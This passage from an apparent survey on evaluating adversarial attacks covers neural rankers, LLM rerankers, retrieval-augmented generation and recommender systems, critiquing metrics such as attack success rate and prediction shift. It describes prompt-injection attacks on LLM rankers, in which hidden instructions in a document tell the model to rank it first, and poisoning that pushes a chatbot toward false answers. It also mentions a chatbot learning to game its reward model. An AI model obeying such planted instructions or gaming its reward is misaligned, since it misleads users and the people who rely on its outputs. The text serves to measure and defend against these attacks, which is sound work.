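| *PRADA* | 59.8% | 1.2% | 13.4 | 74.3% | 0% | 75.5 |
| *BERT Rankers are Brittle* | 76.3% | 12.9% | 22.6 | 99.7% | 4.2% | 744.5 |
| *EMPRA* | 99.4% | 43.5% | 57.6 | 99.3% | 10.7% | 828.5 |
| CRAFT, stronger version | 99.4% | 44.5% | 59.7 | 100% | 22.2% | 940.5 |

On hard targets, the last three attacks have almost the same ASR, but their top-10 rates range from 4% to 22%. The boosts are large because the targets start so far down the ranking. A document that starts at rank 998 and gains 744 places only reaches about rank 254, where hardly anyone will see it. CRAFT's boost of 60 on easy targets is much more useful to an attacker because it moves the average document from about rank 75 to about rank 16.

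The first two attacks have a higher ASR on hard targets than on easy ones, although hard targets reach the top 10 less often. One likely reason is that a document ranked last of 1,000 can only rise, so almost any edit that changes its rank counts as a success. PAT, another attack in the comparison, moved 47% of easy targets up, but easy targets fell 3.3 places on average. Random edits might do about as well. An evaluator can check by making the same number of random edits to the same targets and reporting how much higher the real attack's ASR is.

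The choice of queries also affects measured attack success. Against the same ranker, CRAFT brought 44.5% of easy targets into the top 10 on the MS MARCO queries and 79.5% on queries from the TREC 2019 deep learning track. Part of the gap may come from how Bigdeli and colleagues built the MS MARCO test set. They found a strong attack for 875 of 1,000 queries, trained CRAFT on 800 of those, and tested it on the remaining 75 plus the 125 for which they had found none. Those 125 queries made up 12.5% of the original pool but 62.5% of the test set.

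Boosts are also hard to compare across rankers, because the same document can start at a different rank in each. CRAFT's average boost on easy targets against Qwen3-Embedding was 129 places, even though easy targets are meant to start between ranks 51 and 100 and so can rise at most 99. Bigdeli and colleagues explain that they chose the targets with their main ranker, and other rankers placed some of them below rank 100. Choosing new targets for each ranker keeps the starting ranks in the same range, but the rankers are then tested on different documents. A study that reuses the same targets should also report their starting ranks under each ranker.

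### When nearly every attack succeeds

A large enough attack budget can push the attack success rate (ASR) close to 100% for every model, and then ASR no longer shows which model is more robust. This happened when Tamber and colleagues tested dense retrievers and rerankers on queries from two TREC tracks. For each query, they took three passages labeled 0 and tried to edit each one until it ranked first. The edited passage had to outrank all 8.8 million passages in the collection when they attacked a retriever, but only 100 candidates when they attacked a reranker. The attack ran for up to 512 steps, and at each step it tried up to 256 altered versions and kept the best 16 for the next step.

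Simple edits, such as swapping letters or deleting words, succeeded against the ordinary retriever in 99.7% of attempts. Tamber and colleagues then trained a second retriever on a mixture of attacks. Simple edits still succeeded against it 93.5% of the time, but they took 163 steps on average, up from 62.7. Reporting only the ASR would make the training look nearly ineffective and leave out how much harder the attacker had to work.

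Each failed attempt was logged as 512 steps. If the averages include these failures, successful attacks took an average of about 61 steps before training and 139 after. The true difference in effort could be larger than the difference between the averages, because some failed attacks might have needed thousands of steps to succeed. A curve showing the attack success rate after 10, 50, 100 and 500 steps would avoid the problem.

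A budget of 163 steps at 256 versions per step requires nearly 42,000 requests to the model. The model's owner can easily run that many, but an outsider sending them to a live search engine may attract attention. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024) therefore reports the number of queries an attack sends to the ranker. An outsider limited to 1,000 requests could complete only about four steps of Tamber and colleagues' search.

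A small search budget, by contrast, overstates the benefit of the defense. When Tamber and colleagues cut the search to 64 versions per step and 128 steps, training appeared to reduce the ASR much more than it did under the large budget.

The experiments also tested whether training against one attack helps against others. The table gives results for rerankers, with the average number of steps in brackets. Guided swaps use the model's parameters to choose which words to replace, so they require white-box access.

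| Reranker trained against | Simple edits | Guided swaps | Inserted sentence | Clean NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% | 0.615 |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 23.0% | 0.621 |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 0.2% | 0.619 |
| A mixture of attacks | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 0.3% | 0.624 |

Training against inserted text stopped that attack almost completely but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with word edits. Training against simple edits helped against guided swaps but not against inserted sentences. Passing a test with one type of attack therefore doesn't show that a defense is robust to the others, even on the same model and queries. Training on the mixture gave the broadest protection, and none of the training reduced clean performance.

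The third column uses a different definition of success from the first two, so its low percentages don't mean that rerankers resist inserted sentences better than word edits. In the first two columns, an irrelevant passage has to reach rank 1. In the third, Tamber and colleagues insert an unrelated sentence into a highly relevant passage and count any increase in its score as a success, which is a much easier goal.

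The same test works for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The chatbot itself can act as the attacker by learning to write answers that score high without being good. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with one hardened by the mixture. In one such comparison, an AI judge preferred the second chatbot's answers 46% of the time and the first's 40%, and the rest were ties.

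### How much the ranking suffers

ASR measures whether an attack changes a ranker's decision. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also measured how these changes affect the search results. They tested large language models (LLMs) that read several documents and decide which best answers the query. Their attacks hide instructions in a document, telling the model either to choose that document or to change what it counts as relevant.

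In the first test, they gave a model two or four documents and recorded its choice. They then added the instructions to a document it had not chosen and ran the model again. The attack succeeded if the model now put that document first. They repeated this 4,096 times for each combination of model, attack, dataset and way of presenting the documents. Many of the attack success rates were above 90%. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, though the smallest Qwen3 model was an exception.

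Their ASR excludes attempts in which the model gives no valid answer, so it can be high even when most attempts fail. In an earlier study by Qian and colleagues, which they repeated, one attack on Gemma-3-27B had an ASR of 95%, based on 243 successes in only 256 valid answers, because an error in the attack text had made most answers unusable. If that test had the usual 4,096 attempts, only 6% of them succeeded. With the error corrected, the ASR was a similar 93%, but it was based on 3,815 valid answers and so describes what usually happens.

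Invalid answers can also make a model look safe. Yin and colleagues list an attack success rate of 0% for two Flan-T5 models asked to rank a whole list, but these models couldn't produce a valid list even without an attack.

The second test used a realistic pipeline in which BM25 retrieved documents from the TREC 2019 collection and an LLM reranked the top 100 by repeatedly choosing the best of four. Yin and colleagues put the instructions into every candidate with label 0 and left the relevant ones unchanged. Averaged over 15 models and four versions of the attack, NDCG@10 fell 55%, from 0.6584 to 0.2947.

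| Ranker | Clean NDCG@10 | Attacked NDCG@10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.144 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.193 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.249 | 0.301 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.673 | 0.406 | 0.267 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.700 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.233 | 0.234 | −0.002 |
| BM25 without a reranker | 0.506 | not tested | |

The average combines two very different groups of models. Gemma-3-1B and the two Flan-T5 models lost nothing. The other 12 models' scores fell from 0.691 to 0.235 on average, a loss of 66%, and each ended up below BM25.

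Like DSSM in the typo test, Gemma-3-1B is stable but ranks badly. It often failed to give valid answers, and its score before the attack was less than half of BM25's. Flan-T5-XL ranks well with and without the attack, so its result is evidence of robustness, at least to these instructions. Yin and colleagues think its design may help, because Flan-T5 processes the whole input in both directions before it generates an answer, whereas the other models process it from left to right.

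The attacks had a higher ASR on DBpedia, a collection for finding people, places and things, than on TREC 2019, but they reduced NDCG@10 by less. Yin and colleagues link this to the steeper losses of better-performing models, but the same models ran on both collections, so model size alone can't explain it. The two measures also respond to different changes. The ASR test gives a model a few documents chosen to have different labels and counts every change in its output, whereas a change reduces NDCG@10 only if it pushes a more relevant document down or out of the top 10. The loss in NDCG@10 also can't exceed the clean score, so scores have less room to fall on a collection where the models do worse to begin with.

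Measuring NDCG also changed a conclusion about whether the position of the instructions in the document matters. Qian and colleagues had found that it made little difference to success, but in Yin and colleagues' pipeline, NDCG@10 differed by 0.11 on average between instructions at the start and at the end. A test that tries only one position could therefore understate the damage.

Yin and colleagues call their attack conditions unlikely in practice. The attacker has to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them, whereas real attackers usually control a few pages. The result is closer to a stress test than to an estimate of what a spammer could do. The test also measures only the harm to users, not how far one document would rise if its owner acted alone, because every irrelevant document contains the same instructions.

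### When the goal is a false answer

Some attackers want to influence a chatbot's answers more than they want a high rank. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system passes its top documents to a language model, which writes the answer. An attack succeeds only if the retriever returns the attacker's document and the model bases its answer on it. Retrieval is sometimes the easier step. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the retriever returned one attack's text every time, but the attacker's answer appeared in only 1% to 6% of cases.

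Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, measured the two steps separately. In each of 1,000 trials they added one document with a false claim to a collection of biomedical literature. They then asked a question that the attack program had not seen, and an LLM judged whether the answer supported the false claim. The reported ASR counts only trials in which the retriever returned the document. Its denominator therefore changes with the number of documents passed to the model:

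| Documents passed to the model | False document retrieved | Reported ASR | Successes in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 593 |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 585 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 597 |

The attack succeeds about 590 times in 1,000 however many documents the model is given. With more documents, the retriever returns the false one more often, but it misleads the model less often, and the two effects cancel out. ASR falls as the number of documents grows, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the extra correct evidence, but this fall doesn't mean that the system is safer.

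The reported ASR can hide differences between attacks in the same way. In a harder version of the test, where one document had to mislead users about several facts, *MIRAGE* had an ASR of 47% and an earlier attack, PARADOX, had 45%. But the retriever returned *MIRAGE*'s document three times as often, so *MIRAGE* succeeded in 188 trials and PARADOX in 60. A RAG study should report the share of all attempts that end in the attacker's answer, along with the rate for each step.

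An attack's ASR can depend more on how the answers are judged than on the attack itself. On questions about news events, *MIRAGE* had an ASR of 75% when an LLM judged the answers, but 23% when the judge was an older type of model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Chen and colleagues compared both judges with human labels and found a similarity of 0.96 for the LLM and 0.54 for the older model.

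Some models also give the false answer without any attack. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) excludes these cases by using only questions for which the attacker's answer does not appear on clean data.

### When the edit makes a document relevant

All these tests assume that the original label still applies to the altered document. If an edit adds a good answer to the query, the ranker should move the document up, but the evaluator would count this as a failure.

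This can easily happen when the attacker adds whole sentences. Bigdeli and colleagues list attacks that failed to lift a document far enough. For the query "what is oxycodone", CRAFT added a sentence to a personal story about withdrawal, saying that oxycodone is a prescribed opioid often combined with acetaminophen. For a query about which county Toledo, Ohio, is in, it added a vague sentence that mentioned Lucas County, the correct answer. If these documents had reached the top 10, the study would have counted them as successful attacks. An assessor using the TREC scale might well have given them label 2, which is for an answer buried in other material.

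In the earlier example with five results, an irrelevant page at rank 1 lowers NDCG@5 by 37%. If rank 1 instead holds an edited document whose correct label is now 2, the loss is 9%.

The targets' original labels need checking too. Tamber and colleagues use passages that assessors had labeled 0, whereas Bigdeli and colleagues choose targets by rank, and a document at rank 55 may already be relevant. The safest method is to have assessors judge a sample of altered documents without knowing which ones were edited, and to exclude attempts where the label rose.

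Many studies instead use a similarity score between the original and altered texts to check whether the meaning has changed. *One Word is Enough* turns both texts into vectors and calculates their cosine similarity. A high score doesn't show that the text's relevance is unchanged. Adding one sentence to a long passage barely changes its overall meaning, even if that sentence contains the answer to the query. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" may barely change the score either. Similarity is a reasonable check for a different requirement, that the attacker's own message has survived.

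### Would anyone notice?

An attack is less of a threat if a filter or a reader can spot the altered text. Liu and colleagues list the usual checks, which include spam detectors and perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, usually GPT-2, a model from 2019. For a text of $n$ words or word pieces $w_1, \dots, w_n$:

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

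Lower values mean more predictable text. Because the formula averages over the whole document, a strange phrase has less effect in a longer text. If an attacker adds ten words with a perplexity of 400 to a 100-word text with a perplexity of 40, the overall perplexity rises to about 49. In a 1,000-word text, the same addition raises it to only about 41, a change that a filter is unlikely to detect. Calculating perplexity for each sentence and reporting the highest value keeps the rest of the text from hiding the strange phrase.

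Predictable text also isn't necessarily good text. Bigdeli and colleagues measured perplexity alongside an acceptability score from a model trained to recognise well-formed sentences:

| Documents | Perplexity | Acceptability (higher is better) | Grammar problems per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *PRADA* | 118.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| *BERT Rankers are Brittle* | 135.3 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
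| *EMPRA* | 40.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| CRAFT, stronger version | 42.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

*EMPRA*'s documents are more natural than the originals by perplexity, but they have a lower acceptability score and nearly twice as many grammar problems. CRAFT's documents are similar to the originals on all three measures, but they may still be detectable because none of these measures was designed to find this kind of edit. Bigdeli and colleagues suggest training a detector on CRAFT's output, which would be a harder test.

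Spam detectors have the same weakness. Many studies use one that looks for unusual concentrations of query terms. *PRADA* reports that, at one threshold, this detector caught over 99% of documents stuffed with query words but less than 20% of those with synonyms, because a synonym attack doesn't leave the pattern it looks for. A detection rate also means little without the share of ordinary documents that the detector flags at the same threshold. Thresholds may not be comparable across papers either, since lowering the threshold flags more documents in *PRADA* but fewer in Bigdeli and colleagues' study.

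Human judges can notice problems that no automatic measure covers, such as a sentence about planets in a text about disability hearings. But they are expensive, so samples tend to be small. If judges flag none of 50 altered documents, the true share they would flag could still be as high as 6%, with 95% confidence. Judges who are told to look for manipulation will also find more of it, including in unaltered documents. Mixing altered and original documents and comparing how often judges flag each kind corrects for this.

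Separate averages for success and detection don't show how many altered documents reach the top results undetected, which is the number an operator needs most. If 80% of altered documents reach the top 10 and a detector flags half of all altered documents, between 30% and 50% reach the top 10 undetected. The share is near 30% if the detector mostly catches documents that rise, and 50% if every document it misses reaches the top 10. An evaluator with the results for each attempt can count the documents that reached the top K, kept their old label and passed the detector.

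## Measuring shifts in predicted ratings under fake profiles

Attackers add fake users to a recommender that learns only from ratings, because it has no text to edit. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues) gives an example with a book that a user called Alice has not rated. The real user whose tastes are closest to hers gave the book 2 stars, so a recommender that copies the closest user predicts 2 for Alice. An attacker then adds three fake users who give the book 5 stars. One of them matches Alice's other ratings perfectly, so the prediction rises to 5.

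Alice's recommender uses a simple nearest-neighbor method. User-based versions usually find people with ratings similar to Alice's, often 20 of them, and average their ratings of the item. Item-based versions find items with ratings similar to that item's and average the ratings Alice gave them.

### Specifying the attack

An attack that promotes its target is called a push attack, and one that demotes it a nuke attack. Every fake user gives the target the highest rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. The evaluator also chooses the attack size, which is the number of fake users, and the filler size, which is the number of other items each one rates. Filler ratings make fake users resemble real ones, so that the recommender treats them as neighbors. The standard profiles differ in how they fill in these ratings:

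| Profile | Filler items | Ratings for them | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chosen at random | Random, around the average of all ratings | The overall average |
| Average | Chosen at random | Random, around each item's own average | The average for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few very popular items, plus random ones | Highest rating for the popular items, random for the rest | Which items are popular, and the overall average |
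| Segment | Items that a chosen group likes, plus others | Highest rating for the first kind, lowest for the rest | The tastes of that group |

Attack names aren't fully standardized, so a study should describe its fake profiles as well as name them. The bandwagon row follows Williams and colleagues, but *Towards Robust Recommendation* describes a version that picks items with high average ratings and draws all filler ratings at random.

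Attack size alone can make an attack look smaller than it is. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) added up to 100 fake users to data on 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, for an attack size of at most 1.3%. But each fake user rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134, so 100 fake users added about 340,000 ratings to a dataset of one million. The fake profiles had to be long because the recommender gave less weight to neighbors who had few films in common with a user. Lam and Riedl point out that an operator could easily spot anyone with so many ratings.

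Papers also differ in how they calculate the percentage of fake users. Williams and colleagues divide the number of fake users by the number of real users, while Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, divide it by the total number of users. An attack that doubles the number of users has a size of 100% by the first method and 50% by the second.

### Prediction shift and error

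Prediction shift is the average change in the target's predicted rating. With $p_u$ for the prediction for user $u$ before the attack, $p'_u$ for the prediction afterwards and $N$ for the number of users:

$$PS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}(p'_u - p_u)$$

Suppose an attack promotes a film, and four users' true opinions of it are known:

| User | True rating | Prediction before | Prediction after | Shift | Error before | Error after |
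|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Prediction shift is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The mean absolute error (MAE) rises from 0.125 to 0.5, and the root mean square error (RMSE) from 0.25 to 0.61.

Because prediction shift keeps the sign of each change, increases and decreases cancel out. If an attack raised two predictions by one star and lowered two others by one star, the shift would be zero. Two measures from Adomavicius and Zhang's work on the stability of recommenders avoid this, the mean absolute shift (MAS) and the root mean squared shift (RMSS):

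$$MAS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}|p'_u - p_u| \qquad\qquad RMSS = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}(p'_u - p_u)^2}$$

In the table, MAS equals the prediction shift, 0.625, because every prediction rose. RMSS is slightly higher, 0.66, because it gives more weight to user A's large change. Adomavicius and Zhang test stability without an attacker. They add some of a recommender's own predictions to its training data, as if users had confirmed them, and measure how much its other predictions change.

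MAS and RMSS measure stability, while MAE and RMSE measure accuracy. The attack moved user C's predicted rating by half a star, to exactly the right value, so a recommender can be unstable without becoming less accurate. It can't become less accurate without its predictions shifting, because an error can't grow by more than the prediction moves. Over the same set of predictions, MAE can rise by at most MAS, and RMSE by at most RMSS.

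MAS and RMSS can be computed over every user, whereas MAE for the target item can be computed only over users who have rated it. Like list similarity, MAS needs a baseline from retraining on clean data, because random changes in predicted ratings add up in MAS, while they partly cancel in the prediction shift.

For nuke attacks, the sign of the shift depends on the convention used. Under the formula above, a successful nuke attack has a negative shift. Lam and Riedl instead count any movement in the attacker's intended direction as positive, so their reported −0.092 for a nuke attack means that the target's predicted ratings rose.

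### When the numbers miss the attack

An attack on one item barely changes the average error over all items. Suppose the four predictions in the table belong to a test set with 9,996 others, which have an MAE of 0.7 and don't change. The target item's MAE quadruples, but the overall MAE rises only from 0.69977 to 0.69992.

Prediction shift avoids this problem because it covers only the target, but it can exaggerate an attack's effect on what users see. Suppose the tenth-best item for each of the four users has a predicted rating of 4.6. The attacked film's highest prediction is 4.5, so it still reaches nobody's top 10. Another film whose predictions rise from 4.5 to 4.7 has a shift of only 0.2 but enters all four lists. The target's hit ratio, the share of users who get it in their top K, would show that only the second attack succeeded.

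The starting prediction also limits the shift. On a five-star scale, a film predicted at 3.6 stars, the average rating in MovieLens data, can gain 1.4 stars, while a film predicted at 4.6 can gain only 0.4. A target with no ratings, such as one of Lam and Riedl's 22 target films, may have no prediction before the attack. Studies should report the starting predictions and how they treat items without one.

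### The founding experiments

O'Mahony and colleagues (2004) added fake users to a user-based recommender and both raised and lowered its predictions for target items. According to Lam and Riedl, they measured the effect in two ways. "Stability of prediction" is the share of target predictions that stay within a chosen distance of their old values. In the four-user example, stability would be 75% with a limit of half a star. "Power of attack" is the average movement toward the rating the attacker wants, or the prediction shift.

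An earlier paper by the same group used "power of attack" for the share of predictions that do not reach the attacker's desired extreme, so a higher value means a weaker attack. In the example, no prediction reaches 5, so this version would be 100%, the same as if the attack had changed no predictions.

Lam and Riedl ran 24 experiments, covering two recommenders, push and nuke attacks, random and average profiles, and 25, 50 or 100 fake users. Each attack used the same 22 target films, which ranged from unrated to very popular. They measured predictions and also counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40, averaging over the possible orders when films were tied. The table shows the push attacks with 100 fake users.

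| Recommender | Profile | Prediction shift | Rise in MAE | Targets in top 40 before | Targets in top 40 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.830 | 0.009 | 0.57 | 10.0 |
| User-based | Average | 1.300 | 0.019 | 0.57 | 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.471 | 0.010 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

The user-based recommender was far more vulnerable. Under the strongest attack, more than half of the 22 target films appeared in an average user's top 40, yet MAE rose by only 0.019. The largest rise in any of the 24 experiments was 0.023. Lam and Riedl note that researchers comparing algorithms often treat differences of this size as significant, so an operator who watched MAE closely might notice some attacks but could not tell from the rise which films were the targets.

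Those 22 films account for about 1% of the ratings, so even if every prediction for them had become worse by the full 1.3 stars, MAE would have risen by only about 0.013. The measured rise was larger, which suggests that the fake ratings also made predictions for other films slightly worse.

In the item-based rows, average profiles moved predictions almost seven times as far as random ones, but random profiles put more target films into the top 40. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on whether strength is measured by prediction shift or list position. This may be because average profiles mostly raised predictions that were still too low to reach the list.

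Prediction shift was also a poor guide to which films were most at risk. When Lam and Riedl attacked the user-based recommender with 100 average profiles, a film's number of ratings explained 87% of the variation in how much its presence in top-40 lists changed. Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote, but the number of ratings did not correlate well with prediction shift. An evaluator who used only prediction shift could therefore have missed the risk to new releases.

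Williams and colleagues used a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 943 users and 1,682 films. They attacked 50 films one at a time and averaged the prediction shift over about 50 test users. For each combination of attack and recommender, they used the filler size that produced the largest shift. Their results are therefore close to a worst case for each profile, but differences between profiles partly reflect different filler sizes.

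Average profiles worked better than random ones, and the item-based recommender was again more robust to both than the user-based one. The team then tried a segment attack on users who had highly rated at least three of five horror films, such as *Psycho* and *Jaws*. The average shift over all users was unremarkable, but among the horror fans, about ten fake users were enough to raise the item-based predictions by 0.6 stars. If such fans made up 5% of users and nobody else's predictions changed, the overall prediction shift would be only 0.03. An evaluator should report the shift separately for the users an attacker would want to reach.

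Their most robust recommender grouped users with similar tastes and made predictions from the groups instead of from individual neighbors. Its prediction shift among horror fans stopped growing once the attack size passed 5%, while the item-based recommender's shift kept rising. Mobasher and three colleagues from the same team published a longer analysis of attacks and algorithms in 2007.

### A limit on the average distortion

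These experiments test only a few kinds of fake profile. O'Mahony and colleagues had also derived a theoretical limit on the error for one target, but it depends on narrow assumptions: every user rates every item, the system predicts the majority opinion among a user's neighbors, and fake users rate like honest ones except on the target.

Yan and Van Roy allow the fake users to give any ratings at all, even if they work together and know all the honest ratings. Their limit applies to what they call linear recommenders. A linear recommender learns a probability distribution over complete sets of ratings, which describes the tastes people have and how common each is. With $p$ for the distribution it learns from real users, $z$ for the one it learns from fake users and $r$ for the fake share of all users, the distribution it learns from both together has to be

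$$q = (1-r)\,p + r\,z$$

If 10% of users are fake, the attacked recommender therefore gives every possible set of ratings at least 90% of the probability that the clean one would. This limits the total distortion over all the items a user rates. For a user who rates $t$ items, the average distortion per item is

$$\text{average distortion} \le \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Yan and Van Roy convert it to a limit on the change in predicted ratings. For ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

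$$\text{RMS distortion} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2t}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

RMS distortion is like RMSS, except that it averages over the first $t$ items a user rates, predicting each one from the user's earlier ratings. Multiplying by four converts the limit to stars on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Share of fake users | 1 item | 22 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 stars | 0.20 stars | 0.09 stars |
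| 50% | 2.35 stars | 0.50 stars | 0.24 stars |

The limit falls as a user rates more items because these ratings make it clearer that the user's tastes fit the honest part of the data. A distortion of 0.2 stars is not negligible, since Netflix offered a million dollars for reducing its recommender's RMSE by about 0.1 stars.

The main weakness of this guarantee is that it limits only the average distortion, so an attacker could concentrate all the allowed distortion on one of the 22 predictions. With 10% fake users, the limit for a single prediction is therefore 0.92 stars, which is enough to move many products into a top 10. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they don't guarantee protection for any particular product.

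The proof also assumes that real users rate items as the recommender's clean model predicts. Many recommenders aren't linear, but Yan and Van Roy prove that some nonlinear ones come close to the same limit with enough data, if the real and fake profiles are each random samples from a fixed distribution.

Nearest-neighbor methods don't have this protection. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, all real users agree and half of the profiles are fake. Each fake profile copies a real one and gives the wrong rating to every item the real user left blank. However many items a new user rates, a third of the neighbors give the wrong rating for half of the items, so the RMS distortion stays at 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1.

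To test the theory on real ratings, Yan and Van Roy trained three recommenders on 4,000 Netflix users and added fake users who promoted half of the 500 films. The fake users made up 10%, 30% or 50% of all users. A linear recommender and a nearly linear one always stayed below the limit, while the nearest-neighbor recommender far exceeded it. For users who had rated many films, the nearly linear recommender was the most accurate and the nearest-neighbor one was the least accurate.

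### A limit on each fake user's influence

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, describes a different way to limit the damage, which doesn't depend on the share of honest users. Their influence limiter checks whether each rater has improved or worsened predictions for the person receiving recommendations.

Suppose someone's 5-star rating of a film raises Maria's predicted rating from 3 to 3.4. The rater earns credit if Maria gives the film 4 stars, because the prediction moved closer to her actual rating, and loses credit if she gives it 2. The system limits the rater's influence on the next prediction so that the most harm they could do is their accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance.

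The operator chooses the largest number of fake users to guard against, $n$, and the largest acceptable total damage, $c$. Each rater starts with an allowance of $c/n$, so all $n$ fake users together can do net damage of at most

$$n \cdot \frac{c}{n} = c$$

Damage means the increase in prediction error, added up over all items. Resnick and Sami call a recommender that meets this limit $(n, c)$-robust.

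The limit also applies to new honest raters, who start with almost no influence, so the system ignores part of what they know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. They also prove that any $(n, c)$-robust recommender must lose an amount of this order in the worst case, because a new rater who knows something looks much like one who is guessing. With $c = 10$, guarding against a million fake users instead of a thousand makes this logarithm 2.5 times as large. To withstand an unlimited number of fake users, a recommender would have to ignore everyone's ratings.

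The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction for that item, not the ways it may later mislead the recommender about other items. It also limits only net damage, so a fake user can earn credit by rating many films honestly and then use it to promote one bad film. Resnick and Sami accept this because limiting only net damage lets good raters gain influence over time. An evaluator who wants to protect a particular product has to measure its prediction shift even if the recommender has an influence limiter.

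### Why most studies moved to ranked lists

Lam and Riedl argued in 2004 that attack studies should measure recommendations instead of predictions. In their logs of 137,991 MovieLens searches, the median user stopped within the first 40 films, so a changed prediction for the 500th film would not have affected most users.

Later studies followed this advice. *Towards Robust Recommendation* lists 22 fake-profile attacks and the task each was designed for. The six attacks on predicted ratings date from 2004 to 2016, while all 16 from 2017 to 2023 target ranked lists. Fourteen of those 16 use the hit ratio. The shift to ranked lists is partly because seven of the 16 use clicks or similar data instead of ratings. The other nine start from ratings but are still evaluated on ranked lists.

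Rating metrics remain useful when people see or use the predicted rating itself. Research on rating prediction also continues, and *Ensembles at Any Cost?* (2026) includes tests on raw ratings. Some recommenders predict star ratings from review text. Fake profiles used against them include written reviews as well as ratings, so the attack budget should limit both. If a site rounds its predictions, the evaluator should also report how often the displayed rating changes. MovieLens displayed predictions in half-star steps when Lam and Riedl ran their study, so a shift of 0.2 stars would have been invisible to some users and looked like half a star to others.

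Reputation systems are another case, because buyers look at the seller's score directly. Lam and Riedl mention eBay users who bought good feedback to improve their scores. An evaluator can measure both the shift in the score and the harm to people who trusted it. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* focuses on the harm. Its protocol helps users decide whom to deal with and limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. In the worst case, an honest user's total loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions per user, so the average loss per interaction falls as people interact more.

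## Measuring promoted items and lost accuracy in top-K recommendation

Raising a book's predicted rating helps its seller only if the book then appears on users' lists. When a recommender shows ranked lists, the evaluator has to measure how many users now see the promoted item and how much worse the recommendations have become for everyone. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2023) defines a good defense as one that keeps promoted items as popular as they were before the attack and keeps the recommendations accurate.

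Some attackers have no target and only want to make the recommendations worse, for example to drive users to a competitor. *Towards Robust Recommendation* describes such attacks as harder to carry out and less common in practice, though researchers often use them to test models. The loss of overall accuracy is the right measure for untargeted attacks, but it can miss a successful targeted one.

### How many users see the target

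The target hit ratio is the share of real users whose top K contains the target. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAgent*, count only the users who have not yet interacted with the target. With $U_t$ for these users and $L'_u@K$ for user $u$'s list after the attack:

$$\text{Target HR@}K = \frac{1}{|U_t|}\sum_{u \in U_t}\mathbb{I}\left[t \in L'_u@K\right]$$

Recommenders usually don't suggest a film that a user has already rated, so counting users who have rated the target film would make the attack look weaker. If 200 of 1,000 users have rated the film and it appears on the lists of 80 of the other 800, the target hit ratio is 10%, but it would be 8% over all users. For an obscure film, the two ratios are almost equal because few users have rated it. Fake users should also be left out of the count, since nobody reads their recommendations.

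Many papers write "HR" both for this measure and for the ordinary hit ratio, which measures accuracy. A high value of this measure is bad for users, while a high ordinary hit ratio is good for them.

Target NDCG also depends on the target's position. It treats the target as the only relevant item, so a user's score is $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ if the target is in the top K and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.1 could mean that 10% of users see the target at rank 1, or that 44% see it at rank 20. An evaluator should therefore report the target hit ratio as well.

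For attacks with several targets, Lam and Riedl proposed expected top-N occupancy, the average number of target items on a user's list of N items. If a target ties with other items for the last places, it counts as its probability of getting one. In their example, one target is second on a five-item list, and another ties with two ordinary items for the last two places. The first counts as 1 and the second as 2/3, so the occupancy is 1.67.

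Dividing the occupancy by the number of targets gives the share of lists that an average target appears on. In Lam and Riedl's strongest attack, this share rose from about 3% to 52%.

The reported changes are percentages, which can be misleading when the starting value is small. Against the item-based recommender, one attack raised occupancy by 229%, but the average list of 40 films still contained fewer than one target. An attack meant to demote the targets raised occupancy by 333%. Demotion is hard to measure with this method because an item on almost no lists can't lose many places.

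### Why the targets are usually unpopular

Attack studies often target items with very few ratings. This is realistic, since new or obscure products have the most to gain, and it simplifies measurement. Zhang and colleagues explain that such an item's target score is close to zero without an attack. Some studies therefore report only the score after the attack and treat it as the change.

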